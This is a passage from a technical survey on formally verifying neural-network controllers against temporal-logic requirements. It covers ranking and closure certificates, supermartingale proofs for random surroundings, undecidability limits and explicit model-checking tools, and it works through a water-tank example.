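Another approach, which Mandal and colleagues pursued at the same time, does prove both safety and arrival for this spacecraft problem. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) presents the results. The proof uses a function V that has to meet these conditions, for three numbers α > β ≥ γ:

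- V is at most β on the initial states and at least α on the bad ones;
- wherever V is at most β and the goal is not yet reached, each step lowers V by at least ε;
- V is at least γ everywhere.

A run starts with V at β or lower and V only falls, so the run can't enter a bad state on its way to the goal. It also can't avoid the goal forever, because V never drops below γ. A second neural network represents V and is trained together with the controller. Marabou checks the conditions, and any counterexamples go back into the training data. For complex systems, a sequence of such functions can replace a single one.

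### Any LTL formula

Ranking functions can also prove formulas that nest several temporal operators. As in classical model checking, the checker translates the negated formula into a Büchi automaton and forms the product with the closed loop. A violating run visits marked states infinitely often, so the formula holds if every run of the product visits them only finitely often.

*Control Closure Certificates* (Murali, Oumer and Zamani, 2025) gives the conditions for a proof of this kind. V must be bounded below, every step from a marked state must lower it by at least ε, and no other step may raise it. A run can therefore visit marked states only finitely many times. The conditions need to hold only at states that a run can reach. The exact set of these states is usually unknown, so the proof uses an invariant instead.

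The automaton has finitely many states, so V can be a separate function of x for each of them. For the tank's requirement ◇□(x ≤ 3), the two-state automaton from earlier is in its marked state if the current level is above 3 and in its unmarked state otherwise. Let V be x in the marked state and the constant 2.9 in the unmarked one. There are four kinds of steps to check:

| Current level | Next level | Condition on V | Why it holds |
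|---|---|---|---|
| above 3 | above 3 | falls by at least 0.1 | the LP above gives a minimum decrease of 0.1 |
| above 3 | 3 or lower | falls by at least 0.1 | V goes from more than 3 to 2.9 |
| 3 or lower | 3 or lower | does not rise | V stays at 2.9 |
| 3 or lower | above 3 | does not rise | no such step exists, since the next level is at most 2.9 |

For the last row, the solver finds that the constraints have no solution, and the companion version of Farkas' lemma proves it. This single certificate replaces the separate proofs that the level falls to 3 and that it stays there.

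Program analysts call the same task proving fair termination. A program fairly terminates if no run visits the marked states infinitely often. *Verifying LTL for Infinite State Systems via Termination Analysis* (Rosarius et al., 2026) uses this connection to check LTL with existing tools for proving that programs terminate. The formula holds if and only if the product fairly terminates. A new tool, MoAT, builds the product and passes it to two older tools: KoAT, which searches for ranking functions, and LoAT, which searches for a cycle that passes through a marked state and can repeat forever.

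KoAT also accepts proofs in several phases, in which one linear function must decrease to its lower bound before the next starts to decrease. Such a proof would suit a spacecraft that first brakes and then approaches its target.

Rosarius and colleagues tested MoAT on 318 C programs with four formulas each and a limit of 60 seconds. MoAT solved 1,222 of the 1,272 cases in an average of 1.1 seconds, while the next best tool, MuVal, solved 1,212 in an average of 5.0 seconds. The programs use integers and contain no neural networks. Encoding a ReLU controller in such a program would require one branch for every activation region, so these results are little evidence of how MoAT would perform on controllers with hundreds of neurons.

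### Certificates over pairs of states

The run that alternates between distance 1 with speed 2 and distance 2 with speed 1 shows that a fall in some quantity at each step isn't enough to prove that a run ends. Murali and colleagues recall a result from program analysis that a run must end if each of finitely many quantities is bounded below and, between any earlier state and any later one, at least one of them falls by at least a fixed amount. The alternating run fails this condition because both numbers return to their starting values after two steps.

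A transition invariant is a set of pairs (x, y) that includes every pair in which a run can get from x to y. *Closure Certificates* (2023) introduced a way to describe such a set by a function T, which must be at least 0 on all these pairs. To prove that runs visit marked states only finitely often, T has to meet three conditions:

1. T(x, x') ≥ 0 for every step from x to x'.
2. If T(x', y) ≥ 0, then T(x, y) ≥ 0.
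3. For an initial state x₀ and marked states y and z, if T(x₀, y) ≥ 0 and T(y, z) ≥ 0, then T(x₀, z) ≤ T(x₀, y) − η, where η is a fixed positive number.

The first two conditions extend the guarantee from one step to any number of steps. The third makes T(x₀, ·) fall by at least η from each marked state on the run to the next. Since T(x₀, ·) can't become negative, the run can visit marked states only finitely many times. For a safety property, the third condition can be replaced by a simpler one, that T(x₀, u) is negative for every initial state x₀ and every bad state u.

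For the tank, with the levels above 3 as marked states, one such function is

T(x, y) = y if y ≤ max(3, x − 0.1), and −1 otherwise.

A step from above 3 lowers the level by at least 0.1, and a step from 3 or lower ends at 2.9 or lower, so the first condition holds. Later steps can't exceed the same limit, so the second condition holds. If y and z are both above 3 and T(y, z) ≥ 0, then z ≤ y − 0.1, so the third condition holds with η = 0.1. For a general LTL formula, x and y each include a state of the Büchi automaton.

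The tank doesn't need this extra machinery, but other systems may. Murali and colleagues divide the marked states into several parts and give each part its own ranking function. This division would be unsound without the condition on all pairs. Using pairs makes the search larger, since a system with six variables needs a function of twelve. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes certificates over single states as inherently conservative for anything beyond safety, meaning that they fail to prove some properties that hold.

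Even a function of pairs may not exist in the form that the program searches for, such as a polynomial of degree 2. Two proposals from 2026 use several simple functions instead of a single, more complicated one.

Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2026), in *Interpolation-Inspired Closure Certificates*, use a chain of functions T₀, T₁, …, Tₖ. T₀ must be at least 0 on all single steps. Whenever Tᵢ(x', y) ≥ 0, Tᵢ₊₁(x, y) must also be at least 0, so T₁ covers pairs two steps apart, T₂ covers pairs three steps apart, and so on. The last function must also satisfy the original second condition, so it covers all longer distances. For safety, every function in the chain must be negative on pairs of an initial state and a bad state. With k = 0, this is an ordinary closure certificate. They report case studies on an LTL formula and on a three-dimensional system that may visit a region only finitely often.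 They find that the chain can succeed where a single function of the same form does not.

The other proposal, *Vector Certificates for ω-Regular Specifications* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2026), uses several functions and lets the bound on each one's next value depend on the current values of all of them. Suppose two tanks with levels x and y swap their contents at every step, so x' = y and y' = x. Both start at level 1 or lower, and the first must never exceed 1. The set x ≤ 1 isn't an invariant by itself, because y might be 2. But if we use both B₁ = x − 1 and B₂ = y − 1, the next value of each is the current value of the other, so both stay at or below 0. In general, the vector B of functions must satisfy B(s') ≤ A·B(s) for some matrix A without negative entries, where s is the current state and s' is the next. For the two tanks, A is the matrix that swaps two coordinates.

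Oumer and colleagues apply this idea to both closure certificates and ranking functions over single states. They report that vector closure certificates sometimes succeed where ordinary ones of the same form fail, and sometimes allow lower-degree polynomials and much shorter computing times. The vector version over single states was the fastest to compute, but it can't use independent ranking functions for different parts of the marked set.

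### Where linear programming stops

The search for the tank's ranking function was an LP because the range of levels was known. If the program also has to find an upper limit h for the level, the term q·(10 − x) in the proof becomes q·(h − x), which contains q·h, a product of two unknowns. Such products appear whenever the invariant and the ranking function are both unknown, as in the search for template polyhedra. They make the problem bilinear, meaning linear in each group of unknowns when the other group is fixed. Designing the controller at the same time adds more products, because V(x') multiplies the coefficients of V by the controller's weights.

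We can again alternate between the two groups, but Oumer and colleagues point out that this generally requires a valid solution to start from. Fixing one number in advance is often enough for a single certificate, but a vector certificate requires fixing the whole matrix A, and a poor guess can make the search miss a proof that exists.

Polynomial certificates need a different kind of solver. The standard way to prove that a polynomial is never negative is to write it as a sum of squares, as in x² − 4x + 5 = (x − 2)² + 1. Searching for such a sum is a semidefinite program, a generalisation of an LP that solvers can still handle efficiently at moderate sizes. But the program grows quickly with the number of variables. A polynomial of degree 4 needs a matrix with 28 rows for six variables and 91 rows for twelve, so certificates over pairs require much larger programs here too. Theorems called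 Positivstellensätze replace Farkas' lemma, with sums of squares as multipliers instead of numbers. Because a ReLU controller is not a polynomial, the program needs a separate set of conditions for each activation region.

Using a neural network as the certificate avoids having to choose a polynomial. As with neural barrier certificates, a solver must check that the trained network meets the conditions everywhere. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes doing this with SMT solvers, and branch-and-bound verifiers such as α,β-CROWN can do it too. Giacobbe and colleagues put the invariant and the ranking function into the same network. *Neural Closure Certificates* trains a closure certificate from data, for systems whose equations are unknown or too complex to use.

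*Verifying Omega-Regular Properties of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Proof Certificates* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) extends closure certificates to control loops with neural controllers. Omega-regular properties are those that a Büchi automaton can express. They include every property that LTL can express and some that it can't, such as the requirement that p holds at every even-numbered step. The next state x' depends on the controller's output, so the first two of the three conditions above have to hold for whatever action the network outputs.

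Wang and colleagues' certificate proves that the loop satisfies the property when there is no noise. With random noise, it proves this almost surely, meaning with probability 1. Runs that violate the property may still exist, but their total probability is 0, as with a fair coin landing heads forever. They also outline how to handle probabilities below 1, and their prototype worked on several popular benchmarks. *Formal Verification of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Proof Certificates* (Zhi, Wang and Zhang, 2026) is a tutorial on the certificate approach. Unlike the bounded checks and lasso searches of Hosseini and colleagues, a certificate can prove nested formulas such as □◇φ without a time limit. However, the search for T is not an LP, and the evidence so far comes from a workshop paper and a prototype.

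### What undecidability rules out

Hosseini and colleagues prove that checking LTL formulas without a time limit is undecidable for closed loops with neural controllers that have memory. Whether such a loop ever reaches a bad state is also undecidable. This limits certificates, because it implies that some safe loops have no invariant made of any finite number of polyhedra with rational coefficients. If every safe loop had one, a program could list all such sets one by one and check each with LPs, while also searching for a violation within 1, 2, 3 and more steps. One of the two searches would always succeed, so the program would decide whether the loop ever reaches a bad state, which contradicts undecidability.

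A program may still settle a particular loop, such as the tank, and the theorem doesn't apply to every restricted class of systems and formulas. In *Verifying linear temporal specifications of constant-rate multi-mode systems*, Blondin, Offtermatt and Sansfaçon-Buchanan (2023) study systems that switch between finitely many modes, each of which changes the variables at constant rates. An example is a hose that fills one of two leaking tanks at a time. They ask whether some schedule of modes satisfies a formula, whereas verification requires every run to satisfy it. Their systems contain no neural network.

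Blondin and colleagues sort LTL into 56 fragments according to which operators a formula may use. Each fragment is solvable in polynomial time, NP-complete or undecidable. It takes polynomial time to decide whether some schedule stays in one convex safe region forever and visits several other convex regions again and again, and the proof uses Farkas' lemma. The problem is already NP-complete for formulas that combine "eventually" with "and". "Until" on its own makes it undecidable, and so does combining "always" with "or", which can express that the system must stay within a union of convex regions.

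## When the surroundings are random

So far, the answer has been "no" if even one sequence of inflows violates the formula. For example, the worn pump that removes 0.3·ReLU(x − 2) gets a "no" because the level can stay at 10/3 if the inflow is always 0.4. Now suppose that the inflow at each step is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 0.4. The probability that it stays at 0.4 forever is then 0, and we ask how likely a run is to satisfy the formula.

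### One unknown for every state

Probabilistic model checkers have used linear programs for decades, but they still have to list the states, because the standard program has one variable per state.

The program is for a Markov decision process (MDP), a system with finitely many states. At each state s, the controller or the surroundings choose an action a, and chance then determines the next state s' with a known probability P(s' | s, a). To find the highest possible probability of reaching a target set T, the program minimises the sum of all xₛ subject to

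- xₛ = 1 for every state s in T;
- xₛ ≥ 0 and xₛ ≥ Σ P(s' | s, a)·xₛ' for every other state s and every action a, where the sum runs over all next states s'.

At the optimum, xₛ is the probability of reaching T from s under the best choices. For example, suppose a pump motor starts with probability 0.5 at each attempt, breaks permanently with probability 0.1, and otherwise allows another attempt. Let x be the probability that a working motor eventually starts, and y the same probability for a broken one. The constraints are x ≥ 0.5 + 0.4x + 0.1y and y ≥ y. The second holds for any y, so the minimisation sets y to 0. The first then gives x = 5/6.

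If the controller is fixed, only the surroundings still have a choice of action, so a guarantee requires the lowest probability of reaching the target. To find it, the linear program maximises the sum of its variables, with ≤ instead of ≥ in the inequality for each action. A graph search first finds the states from which the surroundings can avoid the target with certainty and sets their variables to 0.

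If the tank had six physical variables, its grid of cells would give this linear program 1.6 × 10¹⁰ unknowns. A polynomial-time LP algorithm is little help at that size. The cells also introduce an error, since the probability of moving from one cell to another depends on where the level is within the first cell. Model checkers such as PRISM and Storm often replace the LP with an iterative method, but they still store a value for every state, either in a table or a decision diagram.

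### How the formula enters

As before, the checker forms the product of the system and an automaton, but a nondeterministic Büchi automaton no longer works in general, because the guess needed for ◇□(x ≤ 3) can't depend on future random inflows. Probabilistic checkers therefore usually use deterministic automata with a richer acceptance condition. For example, a Rabin automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair (A, R) in its list, the run visits A infinitely often and R only finitely often.

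A graph search then finds the end components of the product. An end component is a set of states, with some actions for each, in which a run can stay forever and get from any state to any other. It is accepting if a run that keeps visiting all of its states satisfies the automaton's acceptance condition. The highest probability of satisfying the formula equals the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component, which the LP above computes.

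*Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) extends this approach to two formulas. Its LP maximises the probability of satisfying one formula while keeping the probability of satisfying the other above a threshold. In one example, action *a* is always safe and reaches the target with probability 50%. Action *b* reaches it more often but enters an unsafe state with probability 40%. If 90% of runs must be safe, the best controller chooses *b* with probability 25%.

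Wagner and colleagues' LP has two variables for each maximal end component and one for each action that might leave such a component. A worked example with five components has 14 variables. Its solution assigns probability 0.4 to one action and 0.6 to another, which satisfies the main formula with probability 0.3 and the second with exactly the required 0.9. The LP can be much smaller than one with a variable per state, but finding the end components still requires the whole product graph. The method also chooses a controller for a finite MDP, whereas the task here is to check a trained network.

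### Quantities that fall on average

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never higher than its current value. It makes a proof possible without listing the states, much as a ranking function does for worst-case surroundings.

Let I be an invariant, T a target set, and V a function of the state. Write E[V(x')] for the expected value of V after one step from x. A run from x₀ reaches T with probability 1 if, for some fixed ε > 0,

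1. V(x) ≥ 0 everywhere in I;
2. E[V(x')] ≤ V(x) − ε everywhere in I outside T.

The expected number of steps is at most V(x₀)/ε. To prove that the run visits T infinitely often, the certificate adds a condition for the target itself:

3. E[V(x')] ≤ V(x) + M everywhere in I and T, for some fixed M.

Each visit may therefore raise V again, but only by a limited amount on average. The run stays in I afterwards, so it returns to T by the first two conditions.

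For the tank with the worn pump, the interval from 0 to 10 is an invariant, and V(x) = x works for the target x ≤ 3. The mean inflow is 0.2, so above level 3 the expected next level is 0.7x + 0.8. The expected decrease is 0.3x − 0.8, which is at least 0.1. At or below level 3 the level rises by at most 0.2 on average, so M = 0.2. This proves that □◇(x ≤ 3) holds with probability 1, although the worst case violates it. From a full tank, the expected time to reach level 3 is at most 100 steps. (This bound is loose. The average level falls below 3 after nine steps.)

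The original requirement ◇□(x ≤ 3) is stronger, and it still fails when the inflow is random. From level 3, an inflow of 0.4 raises the level to 3.1, and twelve inflows in a row of at least 0.35 bring the level above 3 from anywhere in the tank. Twelve such inflows in a row have probability (1/8)¹², but an infinite run contains infinitely many separate blocks of twelve steps. With probability 1 the level therefore exceeds 3 infinitely often, so ◇□(x ≤ 3) has probability 0. A limit of 3.4 would be safe even in the worst case, because the maximal inflow can't keep the level above 10/3 permanently.

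The proof of □◇(x ≤ 3) uses only the mean of the inflow, not its distribution. The inflows don't have to be independent, as long as the expected inflow is at most 0.2 at every step, whatever happened before. But if the mean is 0.3, the expected decrease at level 3 is 0 and this proof fails. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, propose checking the assumption while the system runs. Their monitor bets on whether V will rise by more than the certificate allows. If the certificate is valid, no betting strategy gains money on average. The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/δ times its starting capital, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ.

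### Other formulas

*Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) extends these conditions to every LTL formula. It uses deterministic Streett automata, whose acceptance condition is a list of pairs (A, B). For every pair, a run that visits A infinitely often must also visit B infinitely often. The certificate has one function V for each pair. On average, V must fall by at least ε in A outside B, may rise by at most M in B, and must not rise anywhere else.

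The formula □◇(x ≤ 3) corresponds to the pair in which A contains all levels and B those up to 3, which gives the three conditions above. For ◇□(x ≤ 3), A contains the levels above 3 and B is empty. V would have to fall on average at levels above 3 and never rise on average at the other levels. No such V exists for this tank because the formula doesn't hold with probability 1.

A single certificate can prove an "or" formula even when neither half holds with probability 1. In one example, a number starts at 0 and then, with equal probability, either counts up through the positive integers or runs through the negative odd numbers. The formula requires the number to be even infinitely often or to become permanently negative. Each half has probability ½, but together they cover every run. The certificate is the function that is 1 on odd numbers and 0 on even ones. It stays at 1 on the negative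 branch, and on the positive branch it falls on each step from an odd number and rises on each step from an even one.

### When the search is a linear program

With V(x) = m·x + k, the expected next value is m times the expected next state, plus k. The condition is therefore linear in m and k, and Farkas' lemma turns it into an LP as it does for ranking functions. For the worn pump with m = 1, the whole proof of the decrease is

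0.3x − 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.3·(x − 3).

It needs a single multiplier because averaging has removed the inflow.

The controller's ReLUs cause no difficulty here because the current level determines the activation region before the random inflow arrives. If the noise affects the sensor reading instead, it passes through the ReLUs, and the expected action is generally no longer piecewise linear in x.

A kink in V causes a similar problem. Take V(x) = ReLU(x − 3), and let y be the next level without the inflow, minus 3. If y lies between −0.4 and 0, the random inflow can carry the level to either side of the kink, and E[V(x')] = (y + 0.4)²/0.8. This is quadratic in x, so Farkas' lemma no longer applies. V may still use a different linear function for each automaton state, provided the automaton reads the current level, not the next one. If the noise takes only a few values, the expectation is a weighted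 sum and stays piecewise linear. Most of the experiments by Abate, Giacobbe and Roy use such noise.

Even when everything is piecewise linear, the type of problem depends on what the solver has to find:

| Given | Unknown | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Controller and invariant | V | LP |
| Invariant | V and controller | Quadratic constraints |
| Controller | V and invariant | Nonlinear real arithmetic |
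| Neither | V, invariant and controller | Nonlinear real arithmetic |

As in the search for ranking functions, products of unknowns make the last three problems nonlinear. In one experiment, the program searched for a thermostat that keeps a room below 310 kelvin and, if the room is too cold infinitely often, also makes it too hot infinitely often. Finding V, the invariant and the controller together took 28.6 seconds. For a similar thermostat with a built-in safety override and a given invariant, the search took 4.6 seconds, and the solver ran for only 0.03 seconds of that. The systems the paper describes in detail have one numerical variable, and one of them has an extra bit of memory. Their controllers are not neural networks.

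### Probabilities below 1

Many requirements hold only with high probability. In *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025) show how to prove lower bounds, such as 99.99%, on the probability of satisfying any given LTL formula. Their certificate has two functions. The first, S, bounds the probability that a run ever leaves a region where S is negative. The second, V, proves that a run that stays in this region satisfies the formula. V must meet conditions like the three above, applied to a Büchi automaton with limited nondeterminism.

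S must be at most a negative number η at the start and at least 0 in automaton states from which acceptance is impossible. While S is at most 0, it must fall by at least ε on average, and its change in a single step must always lie within a fixed interval of length M. The formula then holds with probability at least

1 − exp(8ηε/M²).

The main example is a random walk that starts between 2 and 3 and moves by a random amount between −2 and 1 at each step. If it passes 100, it stops there permanently. The formula requires the walk to be at or below 0 infinitely often. The published certificate uses S(x) = −9 + (5/16)x, with η = −8, ε = 5/32 and M = 1, so the probability of failure is at most e⁻¹⁰, about 0.00005. S reaches 0 at x = 28.8, so the certificate proves that the walk is very unlikely to get even that far.

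To find a certificate, the program writes S, V and the invariant as polynomials with unknown coefficients. Farkas' lemma, or a Positivstellensatz for higher degrees, turns the conditions into polynomial inequalities in these coefficients, which the program passes to an SMT solver. All the experiments used linear templates, but the search was not an LP because the invariant was also unknown. Six formulas for the random walk each took between 0.35 and 172 seconds to verify, with a probability bound of 0.9999. Henzinger and colleagues also found controllers for a second random walk, in at most 47 seconds per formula. Both systems have only one variable, and the researchers report that even state-of-the-art solvers had difficulty.

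The method is also incomplete. A walk that moves one step left or right with equal probability reaches 0 with probability 1, but its expected time to get there is infinite. No V can satisfy the first two conditions for this walk, because they imply a finite expected time. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) presents different conditions for reaching a target and proves that certificates exist with bounds arbitrarily close to the true probability. These certificates may not be linear or low-degree polynomials, so a search with a fixed template may still miss them.

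### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning often computes a value function, which can be converted into a certificate. The value function U gives the expected sum of future rewards from each state, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for a fixed γ below 1. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) show in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that, with suitable rewards, V = 1/(1 − γ) − U satisfies the certificate conditions.

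For □◇T, the reward is 1 in T and 0 elsewhere. The rewards add up to at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), so V is never negative. Outside T, U(x) = γ·E[U(x')], so the expected next value of U is U(x)/γ. This is larger than U(x), so V falls on average. If the expected time to reach T is at most H steps from every state outside it, V falls by at least (1 − γ)·γᴴ⁻¹ on average at each step outside T. For the random tank, with H = 100 and γ = 0.99, this is about 0.0037.

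For ◇□ formulas, this design must also reward the states from which the run never leaves the desired set, so the user must know those states in advance. A second design needs only the formula to decide which states to reward. It gives a reward in B and a penalty in A outside B, and applies the discount only in those states. Its proof requires a bound on the expected number of visits to A before the run reaches B, and a reward that is large enough relative to the penalty.

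Abate, Contro and colleagues tested both designs on a 20 × 20 grid where a moving agent slips sideways a third of the time. For each of eight formulas, they compared two controllers, the first of which satisfies the formula with probability 1 while the second does not. In all eight cases, the certificate was valid for the first controller and invalid for the second, and PRISM independently confirmed the probabilities.

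The theorems also cover continuous states, but the experiment still listed the states, because it computed U by solving one linear equation for each product state. A continuous system would need an approximation of U, such as a neural network, which is left to future work. The approximation would also have to be checked, and a slight error in it could make the check fail because the guaranteed decrease can be very small. With H = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the decrease is about 4 × 10⁻⁷.

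## Choosing between linear programming, explicit and symbolic model checking

Some closed loops don't need linear programs. If a controller manages a stock of whole units, for example, there are finitely many states, and a program can list them and run the network on each one. Running a network takes little compute, so the number of states limits explicit model checking much more than the size of the network does. Linear programming and symbolic model checking avoid listing the states, but they have to encode the network as constraints, so the number of neurons that can switch is usually a bigger problem than the number of states.

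### Listing only what the controller reaches

COOL-MC is a tool for explicit model checking. It starts from the initial state, runs the network to get an action, and adds every state that can follow with positive probability. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear, skipping states that don't affect the property. Because the network picks one action per state, the result is a Markov chain. The model checker Storm then computes the probability that a run of this chain satisfies the property.

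*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) checked a controller that orders platelets for a blood bank. Platelets expire within about five days, so the state records the stock at each of five ages, the pending order and the day of the week. The model has 1,684,220 states if any permitted order may be placed each day, but the trained controller reaches only 5,209 of them. Storm computed a 2.9% probability that the stock runs out within 200 steps, or 100 days. In about half of these cases the stock drops straight from at least 5 units to none, so staff would get no warning.

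Another paper, *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), checked a controller that plans maintenance for three bridges with a shared budget. The probability that one of the bridges fails within 20 years is 3.5%. Building the chain and computing this probability took 51 seconds. A third study, *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), used a model of intensive-care patients that groups about 17,000 patient records into clusters. The table compares each full model, which allows every action, with the part that the controller reaches.

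| Controller | Layers × neurons | States, full model | States reached | Transitions, full model | Transitions reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platelets | 3 × 256 | 1,684,220 | 5,209 | 20.4 million | 41,987 |
| Bridges | 4 × 512 | 156,579 | 27,856 | 50.9 million | 227,468 |
| Sepsis | 4 × 512 | 717 | 717 | 112,821 | 35,045 |

Fixing the controller shrinks some models much more than others. The platelet controller reaches only a small range of stock levels. In the sepsis model, patients can reach every state by chance whatever the treatment, so fixing the controller removes transitions but no states.

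All three full models were small enough for Storm to solve directly on a machine with 16 GB of memory. Gross could therefore compare the trained controller, which runs out of platelets with probability 2.9%, with the best possible ordering rule, which runs out with probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The models' small size also means that these studies don't demonstrate the tool on a system whose full model is too big to build. At the bridge study's speed of about 545 states per second, listing the 1.6 × 10¹⁰ cells of a six-variable grid would take around eleven months, if they fit in memory.

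The number of states doesn't fully predict the time either. In some further checks, Gross fed the bridge controller a false value for the year within the budget cycle. The resulting chains had 18,218 to 27,210 states, no more than the original chain, but took 1,788 to 2,540 seconds. The paper doesn't explain why, but overhead from changing the inputs seems a more likely cause than the model checking itself.

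The most recent study, *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), tests small networks that were not trained. Two large language models wrote the weights directly, as numbers in their answers. In one task, a taxi must complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger while it has less than 4 units of fuel. One network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. After the language model edited the weights to correct the other states, the network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of the states, but its probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0.

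Accuracy counts all states equally, including those the taxi never visits, but a single wrong action on its route can break the requirement. Storm's result revealed the failure, and one more round of editing fixed it. The largest model in this study had 16,496 states, and the networks had at most two layers of 32 neurons.

COOL-MC requires discrete states, discrete actions and a controller without memory. A user can meet the last requirement by adding the relevant history to the state, but this increases the number of states. The tool also treats everything outside the controller as random, with known probabilities. The tank's inflow may take any value within its limits, so a user would first have to assume a distribution for it.

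The tank can have infinitely many states even when only a few inflows are possible. Suppose it starts full and each inflow is either 0 or 0.4. The level then stays above 2, so the pump never switches off, and every sequence of inflows leads to a different level. After 20 steps there are 2²⁰ possible levels, more than a million, and the number keeps growing.

### Dividing a continuous space into cells

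*Efficient LTL Model Checking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems using Policy Extraction* (Jin, Wang and Zhang, 2022) makes explicit checking possible for such a system by dividing the state space into boxes of equal size. To assign one action to each box, the program runs the network on five random states inside it. If at least four of the actions agree, the box gets that action. Otherwise, the program draws new samples. If the actions are continuous, the box gets their average.

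The program then computes the smallest and largest values that each state variable can have one step later. It adds an arrow to every box that overlaps these ranges and repeats the process from those boxes. If an atom of the formula cuts a box in two, as x ≤ 3 cuts the box from 2.9 to 3.1, the program replaces the box with two copies, one for each truth value of the atom. Finally, Spot, a library for LTL model checking, searches the graph for a violation.

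| System | State variables | Cells | Requirement | Result | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a valley | 2 | 1.2 million | Eventually reaches the hilltop | proved | 2,691 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 728 | Never tilts by 90° or more | proved | 5 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 728 | After a negative angle, the angular velocity is eventually positive | not proved | 6 |
| Tora (cart with a rotating arm) | 4 | 1.0 million | Stays near its resting point | proved for 24 steps only | 2,731 |
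| Four cars in a row | 7 | 9,721 | Never collide | proved | 154 |

Building the graph takes nearly all of the time. The network's size makes almost no difference to the running time. For the car in the valley, a network with two layers of 16 neurons took 2,567 seconds, and one with two layers of 200 took 2,574.

The four cars have more variables than the car in the valley but need far fewer cells, because they stay close together and their cells are wider. Each system also starts in a single cell. If each of the seven variables could instead start anywhere in a range of width 1, there would be 10¹⁴ starting cells of width 0.01. For Tora, the program reached its limit of a million cells before completing the graph, so the proof covers only 24 steps.

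These proofs apply to the table of actions but not to the network, because five samples can't show what the network does in the rest of a box. To get the guarantee, an engineer has to run the table in place of the network. In 500 test episodes per system, the tables earned about as much reward as the networks. A proof about the network would need bounds on its output over each whole box, from an LP or from bound propagation.

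### Why grids struggle with liveness

Jin and colleagues attribute the failed pendulum check to the extra paths that the boxes add to the graph. The tank's cell from 3 to 3.5 had the same problem. A cell from 3 to 3 + h leads to levels of up to 2.9 + 0.5h, so it gets a false arrow to itself whenever h is greater than 0.2.

A false arrow like this doesn't affect the proof of a safety property unless it helps connect the initial states to a bad one. A single false loop is enough to make the proof of a liveness property fail.

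Smaller cells help, but how small they must be depends on how far the system moves in one step. With maximal inflow, the pump that removes a constant 0.41 above level 3 lowers the level by only 0.01 per step. Any cell wider than 0.01 therefore loops back to itself, and the range from 3 to 10 needs 700 cells. A controller that acts many times per second causes the same problem, since the state hardly changes between two decisions. Smaller cells also don't remove every loop, since Mandal and colleagues found cycles in their spacecraft graph however finely they divided the space.

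One remedy is to choose the cells to suit the system. The other is to keep coarse cells and add a ranking function that rules out the false loops.

### Letting a solver choose the cells

For the original pump, six cells of unequal width are enough to cover the levels above 3, with boundaries at 3, 3.2, 3.6, 4.4, 6, 9.2 and 10. Even with maximal inflow, a level of 9.2 drops to 6, 6 drops to 4.4, and so on, so every arrow leads to a lower cell and there are no loops.

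Policy predicate abstraction uses cells of this kind, defined by a list of inequalities called predicates. All states that satisfy the same predicates form one abstract state. For each pair of abstract states, a solver searches for a state in the first from which the controller's action leads into the second. This query includes the network itself, so its result applies to the network, unlike a result from the sampled table.

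With the single predicate x > 3, the tank has two abstract states. The solver finds no step from the lower state to the upper one, which proves that the level stays at 3 or below once it gets there. It also finds a step from the upper state to itself, such as from 10 to 6.4, so the abstraction is not yet enough to prove that the level ever falls to 3.

More predicates can remove the loop. One way to find them is to query which levels above 3 always lead to a level of at most 3 in the next step. These are the levels up to 3.2. Repeating the query for 3.2 gives 3.6, and continuing in this way produces all the boundaries above. But m predicates can create up to 2ᵐ abstract states, each query must cover the whole network, and the refinement may run forever or stop making progress. For the false requirement ◇(x ≤ 2.8), it finds no new boundary, because with maximal inflow every level above 2.8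 leads to another level above 2.8.

A ranking function makes the extra predicates unnecessary. The level falls by at least 0.1 per step while it is above 3, so no run can follow the upper state's loop forever. *Bisimulation Learning* (Abate, Giacobbe and Schnitzer, 2024) searches for cells and ranking functions together. It sorts states into classes using a decision tree that tests linear inequalities. Each class has one designated next class, and every state in the class must either move there in one step or stay and lower the class's ranking function. A class may instead have no exit, in which case all its states stay in it forever.

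An SMT solver fits the tree and the ranking functions to sample transitions, and a second SMT query searches all states for a counterexample. The program adds any counterexample to the samples. If no tree of the current size fits, it adds another layer of questions. The final classes form a small finite system that an ordinary model checker can verify.

This small system satisfies the same formulas as the original, as long as they don't contain the "next" operator. A violation of one of these formulas in the small system therefore always corresponds to a real one, which is not true of the grid. The small system doesn't preserve "next" because it doesn't record how many steps a run spends in each class.

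### What the symbolic comparisons measured

Abate and colleagues compared their method with nuXmv, a symbolic model checker, on protocols that synchronize the clocks of several computers. The safety property requires the clocks to stay within a fixed distance of each other, and the liveness property requires them to agree again and again. The table shows the times in seconds for one correct protocol, with a limit of 500 seconds. Dividing each second into more time steps gives the system more states.

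| Time steps per second | States | IC3, safety / liveness | BDDs, safety / liveness | Bisimulation learning, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 250 | 0.1 / 0.7 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 million | timed out / timed out | 1.8 / 31 | 1.2 |
| 5,000 | 62.5 million | timed out / timed out | 34 / 417 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 250 million | timed out / timed out | 193 / timed out | 1.6 |

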